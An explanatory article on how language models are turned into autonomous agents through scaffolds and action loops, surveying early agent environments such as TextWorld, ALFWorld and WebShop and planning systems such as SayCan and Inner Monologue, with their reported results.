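# Large language models as autonomous agents: how they came to act, and why they came to be tested as agents

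## How a text predictor becomes an agent

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a language model decides what to do next. The model only produces text. Other software reads that text, carries out the action it names (a terminal command, a click on a web page, a move in a game) and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. Researchers began building such systems in late 2021, and agents now write software, search the web and analyse data with little supervision. Because an agent works through many steps, each depending on the result of the last, a test made of fixed questions measures only part of what it can do. Researchers have therefore developed separate benchmarks that measure what agents achieve.

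### Predicting text

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, written *p*(*x*ₙ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). A token is a word or a piece of a word. To generate text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The input text is called the context, and the part containing the user's instructions is called the prompt.

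*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) explains two properties of this procedure that affect any system built on it. The tokens come from random draws, so the same context can produce different outputs. The model's parameters stay fixed during use, so it keeps no memory from one conversation to the next. Anything that is to influence its output has to be in the context.

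A text predictor can perform many tasks because a user can pose them as text to continue. If a prompt gives a few English sentences with their French translations and then one more English sentence, the most likely continuation is its translation. The solved cases are called in-context examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested this method on GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, typically using 10 to 100 examples and leaving the model unchanged. On TriviaQA, a dataset of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The paper left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. Later training on human feedback made examples less necessary. Models such as ChatGPT respond fairly reliably to an instruction alone, according to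 *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024).

Prompts can also get a model to write out intermediate reasoning before its answer, which is called a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) did this by putting worked solutions in the prompt's examples. One problem asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After an example that gave only a final answer, the model answered 27. After an example that included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and Google PaLM models. However, it helped only models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than without them.

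Wei and colleagues also ran two controls. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, and its scores hardly changed, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. In the other, the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, and its scores again hardly changed. The reasoning helps when it is in the context before the model answers, which is why agent prompts usually ask for a thought before an action. Many models of 2026 write such reasoning by default, and users can set how much.

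### The loop

None of this acts on anything yet. A model that outputs `ls /etc`, the Linux command for listing a directory, has produced seven characters. For the command to run, a program must pass it to a computer, and for the model to make use of the result, the program must pass the result back. The scaffold is the software that does this, in a cycle:

1. The scaffold assembles the context: the instruction, a description of the permitted actions, often a solved example, and the history of the run so far.
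2. The model continues the text, usually with some reasoning and then an action in a prescribed format.
3. A parser, which is a small piece of code, searches the output for that format and extracts the action.
4. The environment (a terminal, a website, a game) executes the action.
5. The scaffold adds the resulting observation to the history and starts again from the top, until the model outputs an action that means "finished" or the run reaches a limit.

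An environment's action space is the set of actions it accepts. A trajectory is the record of all the thoughts, actions and observations in one attempt, in order.

A question in *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark for agents, illustrates the cycle. The model must find how many users of a Linux machine have a home directory outside `/home`. The prompt tells it to write a thought and then exactly one of three actions: run shell commands, declare the task finished, or submit an answer. The prompt also contains a solved example, which counts the files in `/etc`. The first command in the example lists the directory, but the terminal cuts off the long output, so a second command counts the entries instead, and the answer is 220. The example shows the model the format and one way to recover from an unhelpful observation before it begins its own problem.

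A run on the home-directory question might go like this. The model writes that Linux keeps its accounts in the file `/etc/passwd` and outputs the command `cat /etc/passwd`, which prints the file. The parser extracts the command, the shell runs it, and the observation is a list with one line per account, such as `root:x:0:0:root:/root:/bin/bash`. Colons separate the fields, and the sixth is the home directory. With that list in its context, the model outputs `cut -d: -f6 /etc/passwd | grep -vc '^/home/'`, which keeps only the sixth field and counts the lines that do not begin with `/home/`. If the terminal returns 19, the model submits that number, the scaffold leaves the loop, and checking scripts decide whether the answer is right. This run took three rounds. It could have taken two or six, but by default AgentBench fails any attempt at a terminal task that goes past eight.

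A small error in a model's output can end a run early. In AgentBench's terminal tasks, the loop stops as soon as a reply matches none of the three actions. Liu and colleagues distinguish an invalid format, where the output breaks the prescribed pattern, from an invalid action, where the output follows the pattern but names an action the environment does not have. Other scaffolds let the run continue. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-only web browser. Its scaffold ignored any output that was not a listed command, but counted it towards the maximum number of actions.

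Scaffolds also differ in how much history they pass to the model. AgentBench resends the whole exchange until it exceeds 3,500 tokens, then drops the oldest rounds, keeps the instruction and inserts a notice of how many messages are missing. WebGPT started each step with a fresh context containing a written summary of the current situation, including the question and the visible part of the page, so the model could not see anything the summary left out.

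### The same loop in symbols

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, the paper that made alternating reasoning and action a common pattern, describe an agent by its policy, the rule that maps what the agent has seen so far to its next action:

π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), where *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

Here *o*ₜ is the observation at step *t*, and *a*ₜ is the action that follows it. The context *c*ₜ contains all observations and actions through *o*ₜ. The policy π assigns a probability to each possible action given *c*ₜ. In the terminal example, *o*₁ is the question, *a*₁ is the command that prints the file, *o*₂ is the list of accounts, and *a*₂ is the counting command.

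A language model fits this form with no change to its design. If an action consists of the tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₘ, its probability is the product of the next-token probabilities, *p*(*x*₁ | *c*ₜ) × *p*(*x*₂ | *c*ₜ, *x*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₘ | *c*ₜ, *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ₋₁). When the model writes a thought first, the thought is added to the context and changes all of these probabilities. A text predictor is therefore already a policy for any environment whose observations and actions are text, though it takes experiments to find out whether it is a good one.

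Liu and colleagues describe the whole exchange between agent and environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions under incomplete information. They write it as (*S*, *A*, *T*, *R*, *U*, *O*).

| Symbol | Name | In the terminal example |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | States | Everything true of the machine at a given moment: its files, accounts and running processes |
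| *A* | Actions | Any valid shell command, or the submission of an answer |
| *T* | Transition function | The rule that gives the next state from the current state and the action: after a delete command, the file is gone |
| *R* | Reward | The score for the outcome: 1 if the checks pass, 0 if they fail |
| *U* | Instructions | The tasks an agent may receive, such as the question about home directories |
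| *O* | Observations | The text that the terminal prints |

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the machine got there. "Partially observable" means that the agent never sees the state itself. After the first command it has seen one file out of thousands, so the policy takes the whole history as its input. In noughts and crosses the board shows everything a player needs, but in a terminal a line printed in the first round may matter in the fifth, when the screen no longer shows it. A scaffold that trims the history to save space therefore removes some of the information the policy depends on.

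AgentBench uses its reward only to score the finished run, and the models being tested do not learn from it. Other researchers use this kind of reward to train models.

### An older definition

The word "agent" was in use long before language models, with little agreement on its meaning. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, proposed a weak notion that most researchers could accept. An agent in this sense is autonomous, which means it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state. It has social ability, so it interacts with other agents and possibly with people. It is also reactive, perceiving its environment and responding to changes in good time, and pro-active, taking the initiative in pursuit of goals.

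The loop is autonomous during a run, since nobody intervenes between the instruction and the answer, and its internal state is the history that the scaffold stores. It is only partly reactive, because the agent perceives only what its own actions return. If someone adds an account just after the counting command runs, the answer is out of date and the agent has no observation that shows the change. The agent is also only partly pro-active, because the model chooses its own steps but the goal comes from the instruction, and nothing happens until somebody starts the program. In the terminal example, the agent's social ability is limited to taking a question and returning an answer, though a scaffold can add an action that sends a message to a person or another agent.

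Wooldridge and Jennings also describe a stronger sense of "agent", common in AI research, that characterises agents by beliefs, intentions and other human concepts. The loop does not depend on any such description. They repeat the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's caution that one can coherently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to, but that this adds nothing because we already understand the mechanism. The caution applies only partly to language-model agents, because the loop is simple enough to explain mechanically but the network inside it is not.

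Their survey quotes a 1994 account of the "softbot", a program that issues Unix commands and interprets the feedback, much as a terminal agent does. The basic loop is about three decades old, but using a general-purpose model, steered by a prompt, as the policy is new.

### Model and scaffold

Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, conclude that a language model is not an agent by itself because it implements no persistent loop. It becomes one when software supplies at least a memory that carries information between calls and tools that act on the environment. That software does not include the model's weights or training data, nor does it include the environment, such as the code an agent is repairing.

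Since early 2026 many engineers have called this software the harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026) dates the spread of "harness engineering" to February of that year, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. Some authors use "scaffold" for the parts that exist before a run, such as prompts and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the program that executes it. Gertler and colleagues found that the two can't be separated in practice, because the running program keeps reassembling the prompt. "Scaffold", the older word, can refer to both.

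An agent's success therefore depends on both the model and its scaffold, and the same model can score several times higher in one scaffold than in another. The division of work between the two is also changing. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly train planning, tool use and error recovery into the model itself by letting it practise in interactive environments. Behaviour that had to be prompted in 2022 may now be learned in training.

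A scaffold can also fix the steps in advance instead of letting the model choose them. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide from the AI company Anthropic, calls such a system a workflow and uses "agent" for a system in which the model directs its own process. For example, a script might always print `/etc/passwd`, send the text to a model with a request to count the accounts, and return the reply. The script uses a model and a tool, but it is a workflow because the order of steps never varies. If the machine keeps some of its accounts in a central directory on the network, the script returns a wrong count every time, whereas an agent could look elsewhere. Usage has largely settled on this distinction. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system whose central component is a language model that selects and carries out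 actions toward a goal.

Anthropic advised developers to start with a single model call, use workflows for well-defined tasks, and keep agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. Agents cost more, and their errors can compound. If each step had a 95% chance of being right and no mistake could be repaired, a run of twenty steps would succeed only about 36% of the time. Real agents can do better because observations expose some mistakes in time to correct them, which is much of the value of feedback.

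### From WebGPT to AgentBench

The main pieces came together in under two years. In December 2021 Nakano and colleagues presented WebGPT, a model that used a text-based browser. A model trained only on ordinary text could not produce the browser's command format, so they trained it on about 6,000 human demonstrations, most of them browsing sessions for a single question set. Chain-of-thought prompting followed in January 2022, and in April the SayCan project used a language model to select skills for a robot. In October 2022 ReAct replaced training with a few worked examples in the prompt. Reflexion, in March 2023, had an agent write notes on its own failures, and Voyager, in May, played the game Minecraft. AutoGPT, a program that had a model pursue open-ended goals, drew wide public attention the same year. By August 2023 there was enough to compare, and Liu and colleagues released AgentBench,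 which tested 27 models in eight environments. In late 2026 coding agents read files, write and run programs, and revise them based on the output, for software engineers and increasingly for scientists. Gunsilius and colleagues cite an estimate that annualised spending on AI coding applications had reached $34 billion by September, up from about $4.4 billion in 2025.

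## Text games, simulated homes and web shops: the environments that came first

Two of AgentBench's eight environments, a simulated household and an online shop, were older than the benchmark. Researchers built these and several similar environments between 2017 and 2022 to study agents that read and write language. Most of the agents trained in them were small neural networks that learned to act in a single environment. Their scores became the baselines for language-model agents.

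| Environment | What the agent sees | Actions | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld (2018) | Text describing rooms and objects | Typed commands | The game reaches a winning state |
| Jericho (2019) | The text of a published adventure game | Typed commands | Share of the game's points |
| VirtualHome (2018) | A description or video of a household activity | Steps of a program, such as "walk to sofa" | Overlap with a reference program, and whether the simulator can run it |
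| ALFWorld (2020) | Text describing a room and the result of the last command | About a dozen kinds of household command | The goal holds, such as a clean cloth in the bath |
| MiniWoB (2017) | One small web page, as code or pixels | Clicks and keystrokes | A reward function built into each task |
| WebShop (2022) | The pages of a simulated shop | Searching and choosing buttons | Match between the purchase and the request |

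### Text games

A text game describes a scene in words, and the player responds by typing a command. At the start of *Zork* (1980), the player stands in a field near a small mailbox, types "open mailbox" and reads that there is a leaflet inside. Each game accepts only certain commands, and much of the difficulty is finding out which ones.

Text games written for people were too hard for the agents of the time, so Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018) built *TextWorld*, which generates easier ones. A researcher sets the number of rooms and objects and the length of the quest. Internally, a game is a list of facts, such as "the apple is in the fridge", and a command replaces some facts with others. The player wins when a particular set of facts are true, and the generator can construct a quest by working backwards from that set. For example, if the player must end up holding the apple, an earlier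 state has the apple in an open fridge, and a state before that has the fridge closed.

With a supply of new games, researchers can test an agent on games it has never played. Côté and colleagues tested two existing agents this way on a treasure hunt that scored +1 for the right object and −1 for the wrong one. The agents averaged 0.75 and 0.78 when the quest took one command, but both averaged slightly below zero when it took five commands on a map of the same size.

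*Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) went back to games written for people. Its platform, Jericho, connects agents to games such as *Zork* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and uses each game's own score as the reward. Many of these games never state a goal. A game may, for example, describe a room and a ringing telephone and leave the player to work out what to do (Hartmann and Koller, 2024, *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents*).

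### Simulated homes

For *VirtualHome*, Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018) asked crowdworkers to describe household activities and then write them as programs a robot could follow. One program for watching television has five steps: walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit down, and watch. The dataset holds 2,821 programs, and a 3D simulator of furnished homes can animate the 12 most common actions.

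The network that Puig and colleagues trained wrote the whole program before the simulated character moved, so it received no observations along the way. They scored a program by finding the longest series of steps it shares, in order, with the reference program, and dividing by the length of the longer of the two. If the reference is a five-step program for watching television, a program that leaves out only the walk to the sofa scores 4/5. A program with a high score may still be impossible to carry out, so they also measured the share of programs the simulator could run. This second measure is not enough alone, because an empty program always runs. On descriptions of activities limited to the 12 animated actions, their best network averaged an overlap of 0.74, but only 39.8% of its programs ran. Researchers later used VirtualHome to test whether large language models could write such plans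 without being trained to.

In *ALFWorld*, Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) gave an agent feedback after every action. They started from ALFRED, a set of household tasks in a 3D simulator, and used TextWorld to build a matching text game for each scene. An agent could then learn in text, which was about seven times faster than learning in 3D, and try out its skills in the simulator.

In one game, the agent reads a list of the furniture in a bathroom and must put a clean cloth in the bath. It opens a drawer and finds a candle, then goes to the countertop, takes a cloth, cleans it at the sink and puts it in the bath. A command that fails returns only "Nothing happens". The game ends as soon as the clean cloth is in the bath. Hartmann and Koller note that ending the game automatically makes tasks in such environments easier, because the agent does not have to recognise that it has finished.

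### Web pages

MiniWoB is a set of about 100 small web tasks, such as clicking a button, logging in or booking a flight on a toy page. It comes from World of Bits, a platform that Tianlin Shi, Andrej Karpathy and colleagues presented in 2017. According to *SeeClick* (2024), a random seed varies the details of each task, producing up to billions of versions, and the environment itself determines whether the agent succeeded. An enlarged set, MiniWoB++, has 125 page designs. *OpenHands* (2024) describes the MiniWoB++ tasks as easier than those on realistic sites because they need few steps, stay on one page and come with detailed directions.

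Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, wanted tasks that required decisions across many pages. They filled a simulated shop with 1.18 million products from Amazon and collected 12,087 shopping requests from crowdworkers. The agent can search for a phrase on the search page and choose a button on any other page. The run ends when it buys something, and it then receives a reward between 0 and 1:

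*r* = *r*(type) × (matching attributes + matching options + price met) / (requested attributes + requested options + 1)

"Price met" is 1 if the product is within the price limit and 0 otherwise. One request is for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. It has four conditions: two attributes (waterproof and soft sole), one option (the colour) and the price limit. An agent that buys the right shoe but does not select the colour earns 3/4. The factor *r*(type) lowers the reward for the wrong kind of product, because different kinds can share an attribute. Butter and plant-based meat, for example, can both be "cruelty-free". A run counts as a success only if the reward is exactly 1.

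### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy according to the rewards that follow. The strongest agent in the Jericho experiments, the Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN), learns a function *Q*(*o*, *a*), which estimates the total future reward after taking action *a* on seeing observation *o*. Training moves each estimate towards

*r* + γ max *Q*(*o*′, *a*′)

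where *r* is the reward just received, *o*′ is the next observation, the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With repetition, the value of a reward spreads back to the earlier actions that led to it. At the start of *Zork*, a trained agent's estimates were 15.78 for opening the mailbox and 13.64 for going west. The agent picks actions at random, but favours those with high estimates.

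This method needs rewards to learn from, and text games give few. According to Côté and colleagues, a player who makes no mistakes usually gets one positive reward every 10 to 20 steps. A beginner may go much longer without one.

The number of possible commands makes the search harder still. Hausknecht and colleagues calculate that a vocabulary of 700 words allows 240 billion four-word commands. The game can interpret perhaps 100 million of these, and only about a hundred change anything in a given situation. Jericho provides templates such as "put ___ in ___", which cut the number of possibilities to about 98 million. It can also try out candidate commands, restore the game after each one and give the agent a list of those that had an effect.

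DRRN chose from that list and averaged 10.7% of the maximum score over 32 games. A second learner, which had to fill in the templates itself, scored 6.1%, and choosing at random among a few basic commands scored 1.8%. Hausknecht and colleagues trained DRRN separately for each game, with 1.6 million interactions per run. NAIL, a program of handwritten rules that played each game once with no training, scored 4.9%.

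### Learning from demonstrations

Imitation learning avoids the wait for rewards by training a network to predict what an expert did, but it requires an expert. It was often combined with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018) reports that the original MiniWoB system learned from about 200 demonstrations on average before reinforcement learning began. The paper's method needed only 10, because it used them to limit which actions the agent tried.

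Reinforcement learning made no meaningful progress on ALFWorld. The agent wrote its commands token by token, and Shridhar and colleagues estimated the chance of randomly generating a valid ten-token command at about 7 in 10⁴⁴. Listing the possible commands did not solve the problem, because some scenes had thousands at each step.

The agent, BUTLER, was trained by imitation instead. Recorded demonstrations cover only situations that an expert got into, so a network trained on them may reach an unfamiliar one after its first mistake. BUTLER therefore chose its own actions during training, while a handwritten expert program supplied the correct action for each situation it reached. After 100,000 practice games, BUTLER completed 40% of tasks in familiar rooms and 37% in new ones. An otherwise similar network trained only on recorded demonstrations completed 10% and 9%.

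BUTLER's 37% is a generous figure. It comes from the training run with the best final training score out of eight, and another table in the same paper gives 35%. BUTLER could also try up to five alternatives when a command failed, and without them it completed 22% of tasks in new rooms. In the 3D homes, where it depended on an object detector and had to move around obstacles, it completed 10%.

For WebShop, Yao and colleagues trained two small language models on 1,012 human shopping sessions, one to write search queries and the other to choose buttons. They then improved the button-choosing model with reinforcement learning.

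| WebShop agent | Average reward × 100 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the exact request and buy the first result | 45.6 | 9.6% |
| Imitation | 59.9 | 29.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% |

Reinforcement learning without demonstrations did worse than the fixed rule in the first row. Adding it after imitation raised the average reward but not the success rate. The agent's runs shortened from an average of 9.4 steps to 4.8, and it selected the right options less often, so more of its purchases were nearly but not fully right. Choosing products was harder than searching for them. When Yao and colleagues replaced the choosing model with a program that could see the hidden reward and try every product found, even the unedited request worked as a search query 85.4% of the time.

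The ReAct paper later compared its prompted agent with these results on ALFWorld and WebShop. The WebShop experiments also hinted at why language models would do well. When the model that chose buttons started with random weights instead of weights trained on ordinary text, its success rate fell by nearly two-thirds.

### CALM: a language model suggests commands

Shunyu Yao, the lead author of both WebShop and ReAct, had already used a language model to deal with the huge number of commands in text games. Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) reasoned in *Keep CALM and Explore* that people rarely consider most of the commands a game allows. In one room of *Zork*, for example, a rug lies on the floor and a door is nailed shut. A human player is more likely to move the rug, which reveals a trapdoor, than to knock on the door.

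Their system, CALM, splits the decision between two networks:

1. GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, reads the previous observation, the previous command and the current observation.
2. It writes the 30 commands it considers most likely.
3. DRRN, the reinforcement learner from the Jericho experiments, estimates the future reward for each one and chooses.
4. The game's points train DRRN, while GPT-2 stays fixed.

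Before this, Yao and colleagues had built CALM by training GPT-2 on transcripts of people playing text games together, excluding the test games. CALM averaged 9.4% of the maximum score on 28 Jericho games, compared with 5.6% for NAIL, the best earlier system that worked without a list of valid commands. The paper reports this gain of 3.8 percentage points as a 69% improvement, which is relative to NAIL's score. DRRN averaged 13.0% when Jericho supplied the valid commands. But CALM beat both agents that had this help on eight games, possibly because Jericho's list includes pointless commands such as "throw egg at sword".

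Both halves of the system were necessary. Random choice among GPT-2's suggestions scored 1.8%, and GPT-2 without the game transcripts wrote commands that the games could not interpret. A version trained on the transcripts but not on ordinary text scored 6.8%. CALM reduced the problem of too many commands, and its language model's knowledge carried over to new games, but DRRN still needed a million steps of practice on each one.

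### Limits and later use

By 2023, language models could attempt such tasks from a prompt alone, and Liu and colleagues argued in the AgentBench paper that the existing environments tested them poorly. They wrote that text games had closed sets of actions and tested little besides common sense. Simulators with images did not reflect what people used language models for, and text-only models could not use them. Most benchmarks also covered a single environment, so a score was weak evidence of an agent's general ability.

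The complaint about closed actions fits ALFWorld better than Jericho, where a player can type billions of different commands. Jericho's games still respond only to commands their programmers anticipated, whereas an agent at a computer terminal can write a new program. Images have become less of a problem as models have learned to process them, and they were never a problem in ALFWorld's text version. AgentBench itself adopted both ALFWorld and WebShop. The complaint about lack of variety was harder to answer, because an agent that shops well in WebShop might be useless at a terminal.

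Several of the environments remain in use, often for research on how agents learn. *TALES* (2025) collects text adventures, including 54 Jericho games. *BALROG* (2024) tested language models on three kinds of TextWorld game. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses ALFWorld to study agents in changing surroundings. Researchers have also used ALFWorld to check whether automated methods can identify which steps in a run mattered. *S³Gym* (2026) cites a recent audit in which three such methods, including scores from a language model, did no better than chance when compared with replays of the runs.

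Researchers now use MiniWoB mainly as a simple setting for studying training and transfer. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) uses its tasks to study training methods. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) runs 625 of them to test whether skills learned on other websites carry over. *LifeMem* (2026), which studies how agents reuse experience, uses MiniWoB++ as the easier of two web environments. The harder one, Mind2Web, draws its tasks from real sites such as Airbnb.

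## Language models as planners

A plan is a series of actions meant to lead from the present situation to a goal. The agents described so far learned to act from demonstrations or from long practice in one environment. A large language model has already processed many descriptions of how people cook, clean and fetch things, so in 2022 several groups of researchers took a shortcut by asking one for a plan and having other software carry it out.

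A language model's plan can fail in two ways. It may name actions or objects that the environment does not have, which is a failure of grounding (tying the model's words to things that exist there). Or every action may exist, but the plan may still miss the goal because one step blocks or undoes another. The early work on households and robots dealt mainly with grounding. The later dispute over whether language models can plan at all is about the second kind of failure.

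### Matching each step to a permitted action

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022), Huang, Abbeel and colleagues used VirtualHome, the simulated household for which researchers had earlier trained small networks to write programs. Without training GPT-3 further, they showed it one household task with its steps, followed by the name of a new task, such as "make breakfast", and let it continue.

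GPT-3's plans were sensible, but the VirtualHome simulator could rarely run them. It recognises 42 kinds of action, which combine with its objects into 47,522 permitted steps. "Microwave the chocolate milk" is not one of them, and "open TV" has to be written as "switch on TV". A plan that uses only permitted steps can still fail, for example if it involves taking milk from a fridge that is still closed.

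Huang and colleagues therefore measured both executability and correctness. Executability is the share of plans that the simulator can read and run without breaking conditions like the one about the fridge. To measure correctness, ten human annotators judged whether each plan's steps would complete the task. A plan to wander around the house is executable but not correct, and a simulator cannot execute a friend's instructions for making tea even though they are probably correct.

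Their method for grounding a plan works one step at a time:

1. A program searches 204 tasks with known plans for the one most similar to the new task, and puts it in the prompt as the example. For "apply lotion" it picks "shave".
2. GPT-3 writes several candidate phrases for the next step.
3. A smaller language model converts each phrase, and each of the 47,522 permitted actions, into a vector. This is a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
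4. The program scores every pairing of a phrase with a permitted action, and selects the action in the best pairing.
5. It adds that action to the prompt in place of GPT-3's wording and returns to step 2. The plan ends when most of the candidates are empty or no permitted action scores well enough.

The main part of the score is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction:

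cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way and score 1, while (1, 2) and (2, −1) are at right angles and score 0. The program also adds a weighted term based on the probability GPT-3 assigned to the phrase, so that an odd suggestion is not chosen merely because it resembles a permitted action.

With the matched action in the prompt, GPT-3 continues the plan from what the simulated character will actually do. When Huang and colleagues instead matched the steps after GPT-3 had written the whole plan, executability fell from 73% to 40%.

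| Author of the plans (88 tasks) | Judged correct | Executable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 29% | 39% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 78% | 8% |
| GPT-3 with matching | 66% | 73% |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 65% | 18% |
| Codex with matching | 55% | 79% |
| People | 70% | 100% |

Matching made GPT-3's plans about nine times as likely to run but lowered their correctness by 12 percentage points. Some of the loss came from compound instructions such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", which no single permitted action covers. Other plans stopped early because VirtualHome lacked an action they needed.

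GPT-3 without matching scored higher than people in the table, but the comparison was uneven. People had written their plans in a graphical tool that offered only VirtualHome's actions, so they could not always describe a whole task, whereas GPT-3 could write anything. The standard errors were also between 5 and 8 points. GPT-2's plans ran more often than GPT-3's largely because GPT-2 tended to repeat the example from its prompt, which was executable but belonged to a different task.

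A plan is useful only if it is both correct and executable. About 66% of the human plans met both criteria, where a plan counted as correct if at least 70% of the annotators accepted it. The matched plans remained well below that level. GPT-3 also received no observations of the house, so its plans could not account for whether the fridge was already open or which of two plates a request referred to.

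### SayCan: useful and possible

A robot can only carry out a plan that suits its surroundings and abilities. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person who has spilled a drink and asks for help. A language model might suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use if the room has none or the robot cannot operate one. The paper's system, SayCan, controlled a one-armed wheeled robot in an office kitchen at Google. The robot had a library of short trained skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge".

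SayCan does not ask the language model to write a plan. It uses the model to score the description of every skill as a continuation of the conversation so far. A second network looks at the robot's camera image and estimates whether each skill would succeed if the robot tried it now. SayCan then picks the skill with the highest product:

*p*(skill is useful | instruction) × *p*(skill succeeds | current state)

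The second factor is an estimate of future reward, learned by reinforcement learning. Ahn and colleagues gave a reward of 1 when a skill succeeded and 0 when it failed, so the expected reward equals the probability of success. Multiplying the two factors assumes that a skill makes no progress if it fails, and that if it succeeds, it makes progress with the probability the language model assigns to it.

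Suppose someone reports a spill and no sponge is in view. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Skill | Useful | Succeeds now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Find an apple | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

Using the language model's scores alone, the robot would try to "pick up the sponge" and close its gripper on nothing. Multiplying each skill's chance of being useful by its chance of success puts "find a sponge" first instead. Once the robot has a sponge in front of it, SayCan adds "find a sponge" to the text and scores every skill again. "Pick up the sponge" might now have a 0.60 chance of being useful and a 0.85 chance of success, giving it a score of 0.51, probably the highest. In the real experiment, the robot found the sponge, picked it up, brought it to the person and stopped.

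Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions, from "let go of the coke can" to requests that required more than ten skills. Three people judged whether the chosen skills would fulfil the instruction, and three judged from video whether the robot had fulfilled it. Two votes out of three counted as success. The main language model was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters.

| System | Planned correctly | Carried out |
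|---|---|---|
| SayCan with PaLM, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| SayCan with PaLM, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| SayCan with FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model | 70% | 61% |
| PaLM writes each step, program picks the nearest skill | 74% | not reported |
| PaLM's scores without the success estimates | 67% | not reported |

According to Ahn and colleagues, grounding "nearly doubles" performance over the ungrounded versions. Their planning results show a smaller gain. Adding the success estimates about halved planning failures, from 33% to 16%, but raised the success rate by only about a quarter, from 67% to 84%. The version that matched written steps to skills, much as Huang and colleagues had done, failed at planning 26% of the time.

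The estimates helped most where the right action depended on the robot's situation. For eleven instructions, the robot started at different stages of a task, such as putting a drink on the counter. PaLM alone planned 18% of these correctly, and SayCan planned 64%.

The weaker result with FLAN suggested that a better language model would improve the robot's performance without any change to its skills. The two models differed in both size and training data, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered. A better planner could not make up for unreliable skills. In the real kitchen, the robot completed only about three-quarters of what it had planned correctly. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for opening and closing drawers, the system planned all 21 test requests correctly but carried out only a third of them.

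The language model caused 65% of the errors and the success estimates caused the rest. On long tasks the model often stopped too early, bringing one object when the person had asked for two. It also had trouble with negation, as in a request for a snack that is not an apple. It did better on such requests when it wrote a short explanation before scoring the skills.

### Inner Monologue: telling the planner what happened

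SayCan observed the room before each choice, but its written record listed every earlier skill as completed, even if it had failed. If the robot dropped the sponge, the language model still planned as though the robot were holding it. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia et al., 2022) added the result of each skill to the text. Wenlong Huang, who had led the VirtualHome experiments, worked on this with several members of the SayCan team.

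Their system put as many as three kinds of feedback into the prompt. A success detector reported whether the last skill had worked. A scene description listed the objects in view or the parts of the goal already achieved. The planner could also generate a question for a person to answer. The language model needed no extra training, because all the feedback was text.

In the kitchen, Huang and colleagues compared the system with SayCan in 120 trials, including some in which people deliberately made the robot's skills fail. SayCan completed 30.8% of the tasks. Adding reports of success and failure raised this to 48.7%, and adding the list of objects as well raised it to 60.4%. The difference was largest when people interfered. In those trials, SayCan completed none of the tasks that combined driving and handling objects, while the version with both kinds of feedback completed 75%.

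The 60.4% score depended on a person supplying the list of objects in the kitchen. The 48.7% score used a trained network to detect success, so it is a fairer measure of what the robot could do without a person's help.

A second experiment used a robot arm at a table and an automatic object recogniser. The arm had to finish a stack of blocks and sort food from bottles. It succeeded 20% of the time when the objects were recognised only once, at the start. The success rate was 45% with repeated object recognition alone, 40% with success detection alone, and 90% with both. Object recognition revealed blocks that had been out of sight, while success detection indicated when to try again. These figures are rough because each task was run only ten times, but the gain is large.

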